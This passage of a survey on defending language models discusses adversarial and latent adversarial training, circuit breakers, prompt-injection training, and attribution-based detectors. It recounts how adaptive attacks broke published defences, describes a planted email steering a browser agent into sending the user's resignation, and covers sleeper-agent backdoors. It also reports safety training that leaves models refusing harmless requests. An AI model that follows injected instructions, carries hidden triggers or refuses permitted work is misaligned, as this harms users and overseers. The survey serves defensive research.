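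Researchers also have no agreed perturbation budget for text. A limit on the number of changed tokens suits suffix attacks, but not a user who rewrites the whole request, and even a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a request's meaning. People are good at exploiting the freedom to reword requests. Nasr and colleagues point out that expert humans still routinely outperform automated attacks on language models, whereas simple algorithms fool image classifiers far more reliably than people do.

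Attacks on language models are also harder to score. An image test compares the model's label with a known answer, but a language test requires a judgement about whether the reply is harmful. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimate that in some cases most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successful had failed.

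Finally, a model can pass any jailbreak test by refusing every request, much as the smallest networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments gave every image the same label. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how helpful the model still is.

### Training on searched prompts

The most direct approach is to search for jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that early attempts were ineffective and that R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) was the first method to improve robustness against a range of attacks. R2D2 uses GCG to find a suffix that makes the model likely to give a particular harmful reply, then adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely.

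Xhonneux and colleagues write the loss for this kind of training in the following form:

loss = −log p(safe reply, under attack) + log p(harmful reply, under attack) − log p(good answer to an ordinary request)

Suppose that under attack the model gives the safe reply a probability of 0.2 and the harmful reply 0.5. The first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05, the sum falls to 0.22 − 3.00 = −2.78. The harmful term has no lower limit. Cutting the harmful reply's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the loss by another 4.6 but makes little practical difference. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cut-offs to stop training from lowering the loss in this way. The last term rewards the model for answering ordinary requests. Mazeika and colleagues found that without it, the model could end up refusing everything.

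R2D2 updates its attacks only every few training steps, but it still requires a great deal of computation. It also makes models refuse harmless requests. Earlier tests missed this because they used the chat template, the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends, when measuring safety but not when measuring usefulness. When Xhonneux and colleagues used the template for both, the model often refused harmless questions phrased like the harmful requests in its training data.

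### Perturbing embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. These numbers can change by tiny amounts, so PGD works on them almost as it does on pixels. Xhonneux and colleagues use this in continuous adversarial training (CAT). For each harmful request, the attack takes ten gradient steps that change the embeddings to make the harmful reply more likely. The developer then updates the weights using the loss above. The L2 limit on each token's perturbation is 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of the model's embeddings.

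This takes far less computation than searching for tokens. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that an R2D2 attack needs about 128 times as many passes through the network as a CAT attack, and that all of R2D2 training needs 299 times as many as CAT training.

The perturbed embeddings usually match no real token, and no user could type them, so it was unclear whether training on them would help against attacks that use real text. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this on five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that the models became much more robust to GCG and to AutoDAN and PAIR, two methods that write more natural-looking jailbreaks.

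Their second method, CAPO, does not need examples of ordinary requests. It compares the model under attack with the original model on the unaltered request:

h = log(new ÷ original probability of the safe reply) − log(new ÷ original probability of the harmful reply)

Training minimises the squared distance between h and a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2 and the original model gave the safe and harmful replies probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. If an attack changes these to 0.3 and 0.3, h is −0.69 − 1.10 = −1.79, far below the target. If training then changes the probabilities under attack to 0.9 and 0.02, h is 0.41 + 1.61 = 2.02, and the loss is almost zero. Pushing the probabilities further apart would increase the loss, which helps to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

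Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, explain theoretically why robustness carries over from embeddings to text. They studied simplified transformers with linear attention, which learn to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. They proved an upper limit on these models' error when the input is attacked, which falls as training allows larger changes to the embeddings. The result supports the approach but does not guarantee that a deployed model will be robust, because the proof does not extend to real language models and part of the limit stays fixed however large those changes are.

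*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that attackers with unrestricted control of the embeddings almost always succeed, whatever the defence. Its experiments had to restrict the attacker in order to compare defences, for example to 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each of Gemma 2 9B's embeddings. The successful unrestricted attacks barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so even a small change can be harmful. Someone using a model through a chat window cannot alter its embeddings directly, but anyone who downloads the weights can.

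### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations in a network's hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training tends to suppress harmful abilities without removing them, so an attacker only needs to find an input that brings them back. Many differently worded jailbreaks might do this through similar changes to the activations. If so, training against those changes could protect the model from all those jailbreaks.

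Suppose f stands for the layers up to a chosen point and g for the remaining layers. For each harmful request x, the method alternates between two problems:

- attack: choose δ, with an L2 norm of at most ε, to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful reply)
- defence: choose the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), safe reply)

This is the min-max objective used for images, with two changes. The perturbation applies to activations, and the attacker aims for a specific harmful reply instead of any wrong answer. PGD again searches for the attack, but with an L2 budget its projection scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. With ε = 1, a perturbation of (1.2, 1.6) has a length of 2, so PGD halves it to (0.6, 0.8). Sheshadri and colleagues found it best to perturb four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget. They perturbed only the activations for the request, not those for the reply.

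The table shows their attack success rates on Llama-3-8B. The last column combines training against perturbed embeddings and perturbed activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| The attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG suffix | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
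| Many examples in the prompt, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. In similar experiments on Llama-2, training took nine times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The researchers still found ways to jailbreak their Llama-3 model by hand.

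Later work tries to reduce the computation the method needs or broaden it. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate that an eight-step attack accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. They generate the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from certain blocks, and update only a tiny fraction of the parameters. This cuts computation per step by an average of 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. They tested the method on language models that classify text, not on chatbots.

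They also show that protecting only the last token is not enough, because perturbations at earlier tokens still affect it.

*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) removes the need to specify a harmful reply in advance. It reports that models resist jailbreaks much better without becoming less useful or refusing borderline questions too often.

### Robustness and helpfulness in 2026

Perturbed embeddings take less compute to produce, while prompts found by search are closer to what a user would type. A method called MixAT trains on both and needs about as much compute as CAT.

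*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which leaves the attacks unchanged but gives more weight in training to the ones the model handles worst. It weights each attacked example in proportion to e^(loss ÷ T), so a lower T favours the hardest examples more strongly. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4, ordinary averaging gives the last one 25% of the weight, while WARDEN gives it 31% if T is 10 and 87% if T is 1. WARDEN either learns T along with the model's parameters or recalculates it at every step.

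The next table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack and the share of 40 simple, harmless questions that each model answered. For the reweighted methods, it shows the results from whichever way of setting T gave the lower attack success rate.

| Model and training | Attack success | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 85.6% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 90% |
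| Zephyr-7B, CAT reweighted | 3.9% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO reweighted | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT reweighted | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT reweighted | 0% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT reweighted | 1.3% | 100% |

Reweighting helped in most cases, but some of the lower attack success rates came with many more refusals. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues describe Llama-3's drop to 65% as the main exception to their results. Zephyr did even worse with reweighted CAPO, answering only 19 of the 40 harmless questions. With the other way of setting T, Llama-3 still answered every question, but attack success fell only to 4.5%.

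The figures are also imprecise, because the attack tests used only 40 harmful requests. If an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could still be about 7%. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues warn that emphasising hard examples from the training data does not guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

Forty easy questions are a poor measure of the quality of a model's answers. Fu and Wang measured quality more directly by asking a large language model to compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model, Davinci003. A win rate of 50% means the two are equally good. The table compares CAT with their own variant, ER-CAT, which follows from their theory. ER-CAT adds a penalty for stretching some directions of the embedding matrix much more than others.

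| Model | GCG success: original / CAT / ER-CAT | Win rate: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% / 12.6% / 16.4% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% / 7.4% / 7.6% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% / 20.6% / 16.8% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |

Mistral went from usually beating the reference model to usually losing to it. Yet in experiments by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, CAT lowered an earlier Mistral model's MMLU score by less than one point. The two teams used different model versions and training settings, so the results are not directly comparable. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test, and a model might still pick the right options after losing much of its ability to write useful answers.

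Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Their figures support this for Vicuna and Mistral, but on Llama-3.1 ER-CAT lost another 16 points of win rate for a one-point gain against GCG. Another suffix attack, BEAST, also succeeded more often against ER-CAT (9.0%) than against CAT (4.4%).

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are meant to stop harmful output by disrupting the activations that lead to it. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful text until they are orthogonal (at right angles) to those of the original model. The later layers learned to continue from the original activations, so they can no longer produce a coherent harmful reply. In principle this works for any jailbreak, because it depends on what the model is about to write, not on how the user asked.

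*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compares circuit breakers with other defences on four models. All the defences made the models safer, but circuit breakers reduced fluency almost to zero on three of the four models. The researchers count this as a loss of usefulness, although they measured fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are partly meant to disrupt. A polite refusal would be better than gibberish, but the result does not show that circuit breakers damage answers to ordinary questions.

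In the same comparison, latent adversarial training gave the highest safety scores on three of the four models, ahead of the researchers' own method, which adjusts activations at run time. Their method let them choose how much usefulness to trade for safety, whereas latent adversarial training fixes that balance in the model's weights.

### Training against prompt injection

To resist prompt injection, a model should learn to ignore the injected instruction and complete the user's task, rather than refuse it. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction should still summarise the email. StruQ (2024) therefore separates each input into an instruction part and a data part, and trains the model on examples with instructions planted in the data. The correct reply in each example answers only the user's instruction.

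SecAlign adds a wrong reply to each training example. For the email, the preferred reply would be the summary and the rejected reply would be whatever the hidden instruction asked for. As in CAPO, training makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Meta SecAlign (2025) applies this method to a large open model intended for use in agents. The paper reports that a fixed set of injections succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a test in which agents use tools such as email and calendars.

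Both methods train the model to make a distinction that its architecture does not enforce, so the protection depends on how well the training examples represent future attacks.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues, a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested this in October 2025. They chose 12 published defences and adapted their attacks to each, using four families of search. Three were automated:

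- gradient-based search over tokens
- reinforcement learning, where an attacking model improves by learning which prompts succeed
- evolutionary search, where a language model repeatedly modifies the most promising prompts

The fourth was a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero.

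| Type of defence | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|
| Special instructions in the prompt (3 defences) | above 95% |
| Training: circuit breakers | 100% |
| Training: StruQ | every case tested |
| Training: Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detectors (4) | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Hidden checks the attacker is not supposed to know (2) | 95% for one, every case for the other |

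The result for Meta SecAlign is on AgentDojo, the same benchmark on which the figure for fixed attacks was 2%. Most of the successful attacks on the trained defences passed off the attacker's text as instructions from the system, a confusion that StruQ and SecAlign train models to avoid.

In a selected set of tests, the automated evolutionary search broke the defence in 69% of cases, while human participants broke it in all of them. A case counted as a human success if any one of the hundreds of participants succeeded, so the result does not show that each person could break every defence.

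A success rate of 96% also does not mean that 96% of ordinary attacks would work, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and many attempts, and the attackers could learn from each failure. Even without learning anything, an attacker who made 160 attempts, each with an independent 2% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. A real service might notice and block someone who made that many attempts. But Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not secure if an attacker can overcome it with a day of rented computing. They designed their tests to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much it would cost.

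They compare their results with the history of image classifiers, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed. In their view, only training that optimises the attack inside the training loop has made models meaningfully more robust, and only against the kinds of attack it optimised. This matches the evidence on images, including the collapse of training on one-step attacks and the failure of networks on changes outside the budget used in training.

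However, the paper does not test this claim directly for language models. The 12 defences did not include R2D2, CAT, CAPO or latent adversarial training, which all optimise attacks during training. Data Sentinel, one of the hidden-check defences, did train its detector with a min-max objective, but the attackers got past it every time. Optimising attacks during training may be necessary, but this case suggests that it is not enough when real attackers can search a much larger space than the training did.

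In tests, models trained with CAT or its successors have resisted several attacks not used in their training, including some that rewrite the whole request. But the figures above come mostly from standard attacks run on a few dozen requests, the kind of evaluation that Nasr and colleagues criticise. It is unclear how well these methods would withstand an attack designed to defeat them with comparable effort.

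### Training deployed agents

Developers of commercial agents have responded by continuously searching for new attacks. OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, as saying that the company had rewarded the model during training for ignoring malicious instructions. He also called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem".

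Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more elaborate system, which used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find injections. The attacking model can try an injection in a simulator, see how the agent reasons and acts, and revise the injection before submitting it. OpenAI does not show these reasoning traces to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over real ones. In one demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

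OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on these attacks, giving priority to those that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. This method is much closer to the min-max objective than training on a fixed list of attacks, because the attacker keeps learning as the agent improves. But training alternates between the attacker and each new version of the agent, so an outsider may find a new attack before the next update.

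OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the training, so it is impossible to tell how much the training helped. The company says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that it aims to make attacks more difficult and costly. It also uses the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and advises users to give the agent narrow instructions and access only to the accounts it needs. In a separate account of its defences, OpenAI describes research called Instruction Hierarchy, in which models are trained to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones, and calls robustness "a hard, open problem".

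Later evidence suggests that the strongest models have improved but remain vulnerable. *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026) reports that an attacking model starting from scratch failed on every attempt against recent models such as GPT-6-Luna. But with suitable training, an attacker that learned to defeat GPT-5.6-Terra also succeeded against six other leading models it had never trained on, including GPT-6-Luna. If attacks carry over between models this easily, a developer can't rely on limiting access to its own model while training the next version.

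### Planted behaviour

Adversarial training can also fail to remove harmful behaviour that someone has planted in a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor that made them behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, adversarial training did not reliably remove the backdoor and could strengthen it.

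A search has almost no chance of finding an arbitrary trigger, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token triggers alone. The search may instead find other prompts that provoke the same behaviour. Training on those can teach the model to tell them apart from the real trigger, so that it behaves well in tests but still misbehaves when the trigger appears.

Latent adversarial training avoids this problem because it does not have to find the trigger. A trigger works by changing the model's activations, and the attack used in training can search directly for a change that produces the harmful behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues added this to a standard method that trains models to prefer good replies to bad ones. They report that it removed planted backdoors much more effectively than the standard method alone, without knowledge of the trigger and with only a vague description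 of the harmful behaviour. In one case, ordinary replies scored 3.08 on average, which was lower than the 3.56 for the standard method alone but higher than the 2.64 before either kind of training.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the sleeper-agent problem, but their method needs at least a rough description of the behaviour to remove. They had one because they were working with known backdoors. For example, a developer who does not suspect that a model inserts flaws into the code it writes would have no reason to train against that behaviour.

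## Can explanations expose an attack?

Explanations can expose many attacks that were not designed to evade explanation-based detectors. In one test on network traffic, a detector that looks for unusual explanations caught at least 99% of standard attacks and raised few false alarms. But attackers who know about a detector can often get past it, and researchers have tested few explanation-based detectors against such attackers. Heatmaps also have not reliably helped people notice when a model is wrong.

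### How attribution methods score an input

An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. The main methods give different scores for a simple alarm whose output is the larger of two sensor readings, max(x₁, x₂), when the readings are 1 and 0.99.

Gradient saliency scores each input by how fast the output would change if that input changed slightly:

score of input i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

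A small change to x₁ changes the maximum by the same amount, while a small change to x₂ has no effect, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0. For an image, software computes the whole gradient in one backward pass and displays its size at each pixel as a heatmap.

Integrated gradients compares the input with a baseline, such as a black image. As *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) describes, software moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way:

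score of input i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

With a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is larger than x₂ all along the line, so the scores are again 1 and 0. They add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Researchers call a method complete if its scores always do this.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't need gradients. It replaces random groups of features with neutral values, runs the model on each altered copy and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. The alarm's input has only four possible copies, which keep both readings, x₁ alone, x₂ alone or neither. The alarm's outputs for these are 1, 1, 0.99 and 0. If all four copies get equal weight, the output averages 1 with x₁ and 0.495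 without it, so x₁ scores 0.505. The same calculation gives x₂ a score of 0.495.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the output when it joins. If x₁ joins first, it adds 1 and x₂ adds nothing. If x₂ joins first, it adds 0.99 and x₁ adds 0.01. The averages are 0.505 and 0.495, the same as LIME's, although the two methods usually differ on larger problems. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, write the result as a sum:

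output ≈ average output on background data + sum of the features' scores

An exact calculation for 39 features would involve 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion, so in practice software approximates the scores.

The methods give different explanations for the alarm because they use different meanings of "contributed". The gradient measures the effect of changing a reading slightly, whereas SHAP measures the effect of having the reading at all.

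### Unusual explanations as a warning

A classifier may rely on unusual parts of an attacked image to label it. Its label for a clean photograph of a stop sign might depend mostly on the red octagon, while its label for an attacked copy might depend on thousands of faintly altered pixels across the background. If so, software could compute the attributions for every incoming image and flag images whose attributions are unusual.

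In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested this idea with leave-one-out scores. The score of each pixel value is the drop in the chosen label's probability when that value is set to zero. The scores were more spread out on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. Yang and colleagues measured the spread with the interquartile range, the width of the interval that contains the middle half of the scores. If the middle half of a clean image's scores lay between −0.001 and 0.001, the range would be 0.002. A detector with a threshold of 0.01 would accept that image and flag an attacked image with a range of 0.02.

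"ML-LOO: Detecting Adversarial Examples with Feature Attribution" suggests that attacks push images into an unstable region near the boundary between labels, so the signal weakens when the attacker moves the image well past the boundary and the network becomes confident in the wrong label. To catch these images, ML-LOO also scores how much each pixel value contributes to neurons in the middle layers. But the method is slow, because checking one CIFAR-10 picture takes 3,072 extra runs of the network, one for each pixel value.

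Sharma and colleagues built a more recent detector for networks of connected devices, such as cameras and smart appliances. A classifier labels each flow of traffic as benign or malicious using 39 features, and an attacker alters malicious traffic to make it look benign. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. They trained it on the SHAP scores of unaltered traffic, so it reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly. It flags any flow whose reconstruction error exceeds the 99th percentile of errors on clean validation samples.

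The test used CIC-IoT2023, a dataset recorded from 105 real devices, with 10,000 clean samples and 10,000 for each attack. DeepFool, one of the attacks, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The comparison detector has the same design but was adversarially trained with FGSM.

| | SHAP detector | Comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM attacks caught | 99.5% | 89.8% |
| PGD attacks caught | 100% | 92.1% |
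| DeepFool attacks caught | 99.0% | 66.5% |
| Clean samples flagged | 0.45% | 2.65% |

The explanations changed under attack. The time between packets ranked 33rd of the 39 features on clean samples, but second under FGSM and fourth under PGD. However, the paper gives identical SHAP scores for FGSM and DeepFool on every feature, which is very unlikely for two different attacks and suggests an error in that part of the analysis.

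Even a false alarm rate of 0.45% could be too high for a busy network. Suppose one flow in 10,000 is an attack of this kind. Among a million flows, the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 4,500 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic may also differ, because Sharma and colleagues trained the detector on the SHAP scores of malicious traffic only.

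Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked input a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports 0.982 against PGD and 0.972 against AutoAttack, but only 0.880 against FGSM, the weakest of the three attacks. An operator can't predict the number of false alarms from AUROC alone, because that number depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

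### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks on Sharma and colleagues' system targeted only the classifier. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not try to keep the SHAP scores looking normal.

Earlier detectors did badly once attackers took them into account. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. These detectors used second networks, statistical tests or blurring to find attacks, rather than explanations. They were tested against an attacker who did not know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how it was trained but not its weights.

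An attacker with full knowledge of the ten detectors could evade them all. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector caught 98.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker knew about it, every attack succeeded, with changes to the images only about 10% larger. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of detector had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of it.

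Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detectors had picked up on quirks of existing attacks rather than properties that all adversarial examples must share. Scattered attribution scores may be another such quirk. *ML-LOO* shows that several kinds of attack scatter the scores, but none of them has to do so to succeed. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one network to another, notes that adaptive attacks still often get past seemingly reliable detectors, and its final evaluation includes attacks on both the classifier and the detector.

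### Tracing an agent's actions to their source

Similar methods can protect language-model agents from prompt injection. They explain an action, such as sending an email, by estimating how much the user's request and each document the agent has read contributed to it. If a web page contributed more to the action than the request did, the page may contain an injected instruction.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, measure this with leave-one-out scores:

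support from a part = log(probability of the action) − log(probability of the action without that part)

Suppose an agent is about to send an email, and the probability of this action is 0.5. The probability would be 0.4 without the user's request and 0.001 without a web page that the agent has read. The request's support is 0.22 and the page's is 6.21, so CausalArmor flags the page. Another language model then removes instructions from the page, the software deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading it, and the agent decides again.

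Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on DoomArena, where an attacking model reads the conversation and plants injections in a shop's product catalogue. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. The share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 73.6% to 71.0%, and the agent took 38% longer. The attacker adapted its injections to the conversation, but Kim and colleagues do not describe it as having information about CausalArmor. They warn that a better-informed attacker might evade the system, and recommend using it alongside other defences.

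Before an agent uses a tool, *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs the same step again with the documents rewritten so that commands become neutral statements about what the text says. It blocks the action if the agent no longer proposes it or changes it in a way that does not fit the user's task. No attack from four fixed families succeeded on AgentDojo. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per case succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 6 of 61 with Llama 3.3. Allowing 500 attempts did not raise the figure for Gemini.

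This is the best evidence so far that attribution can withstand an adaptive attacker, but the test was small. Four successes in 61 cases are consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 16%. The attack was probably also weaker than it could have been. It got past Meta SecAlign in 24.6% of cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues reached 96% against that defence on the same benchmark. All four successful attacks on AttriGuard were meant to make the agent visit a website that could pass for a useful source. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time the agent took.

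Neither paper reports how often its system mistakes a legitimate action for an attack, and there is reason to expect such mistakes. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number. The user authorised the payment, but it depends heavily on a tool's output because the agent looks up the number.

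Ahad and colleagues constructed 24 cases of this kind. In each, they kept the authorised action the same but moved one necessary value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. Scores like CausalArmor's moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases, and on average moved further than when the action itself became unauthorised, for example because the payment went to someone else. On the same cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

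These cases were designed to be difficult, so the figures do not measure how often either system would make such mistakes in ordinary use. In a separate test of complete tasks where outside text conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard cut the rate of one unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. Attribution can therefore stop many injections, but it measures what influenced an action, so a developer needs another check to establish what the user allowed.

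### Why attributions are fragile

A small change to an input can greatly change the explanation of a model's output while barely changing the output itself. If x₂, the alarm's second reading, rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the output rises only from 1 to 1.01, but the gradient-based explanation now attributes the output entirely to x₂ instead of x₁.

| Method | Scores at (1, 0.99) | Scores at (1, 1.01) |
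|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.01 |
| LIME (equal weights) and SHAP | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.50 and 0.51 |

LIME and SHAP are stable here because they also test what happens when one of the readings is missing. Leave-one-out gives both readings tiny scores because each can stand in for the other.

Deep networks contain many similar switches, since a ReLU outputs the larger of a sum and zero. A faint change to a picture can flip many of them, and each flip changes the gradient. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that two similar images with the same label can have very different explanations. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues altered an image so that its heatmap showed a picture of their choice, in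 this case a message that the explanation had been manipulated. The image looked almost the same, and the network's output stayed about constant. *eXIAA* (2025) found that explanations from saliency maps, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP could still be altered on ImageNet, for both an older type of network and a vision transformer.

These experiments changed the explanation but not the label. An attacker trying to evade a detector has to change the label while keeping the explanation looking normal, which may be harder. But the results show that explanations and labels can change separately, so a normal-looking heatmap is weak evidence that an image is clean.

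Dombrowski and colleagues relate the problem to the geometry of the network's output, derive a limit on how far an explanation can move, and use it to design more robust explanations. Smoothing is one way to make an explanation more stable. For example, a smooth version of the alarm's maximum is

T × log(e^(x₁/T) + e^(x₂/T))

With T = 0.1, the gradient at (1, 0.99) is 0.525 for x₁ and 0.475 for x₂, and raising x₂ to 1.01 only swaps these values. However, the smoothed output is 1.06 instead of 1, so the explanation describes a slightly different model. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* suggests training networks to be less non-linear, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training makes gradient explanations less sensitive.

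*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a guarantee for models that classify many random subsets of the features and take a majority vote. Suppose 100 subsets vote 60 to 40 for "spam", and an attacker shifts the vote to 45 to 55 by changing one word. At least 15 votes must have changed, all from subsets containing that word, so a score based on the votes can reveal the word. The paper proves that if an attacker changes the label by altering a limited number of features, at least a certain number of the altered features will be among those with the highest scores. The guarantee holds even if the attacker tries to preserve the original explanation, but it does not apply to an ordinary network that classifies the whole input at once.

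### Are explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for faithfulness by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. A faithful explanation should change, because the network has lost what it learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed much the same. These maps can look convincing because they trace the edges of objects, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned.

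Yona and Greenfeld replied in 2021 that some of these results may reflect the tasks that Adebayo and colleagues chose rather than flaws in the methods. Passing the test is also only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still describe them wrongly.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Suppose two models each take a single number, and both output 0 at the baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1. Model A's output rises steadily between these points, while model B's climbs to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. A complete method has to give the input a score of 1 in both cases, but increasing the input slightly from 1 raises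 model A's output and lowers model B's. Someone who sees only the score can do no better than guess which way the output will move.

The theorem assumes that the range of possible models is rich enough to include both kinds of behaviour, as it is for neural networks. If an analyst already knows that a model is linear, the score is enough to answer the question. The theorem also applies only to conclusions drawn from the attribution alone. An analyst who can run the model could increase the input slightly and see how the output changes. The plain gradient, which is not complete, also answers the question for a small enough change, although its answer flipped when one of the alarm's readings rose by 0.02.

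*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) finds a related conflict when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. Suppose two networks are equally accurate, but one relies mainly on feature x₁ and the other on a nearly identical feature, x₂. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one network and x₂ first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Reporting x₁ and x₂ as tied avoids the conflict, but the ranking is then no longer complete, in the sense of putting every pair of features in order.

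Attributions may still help detect attacks, because a detector only needs scores that differ between clean and attacked inputs, and even an unfaithful explanation can provide them. These results matter more for an analyst who reads a heatmap to work out what an attacker changed.

### Do heatmaps help people or attackers?

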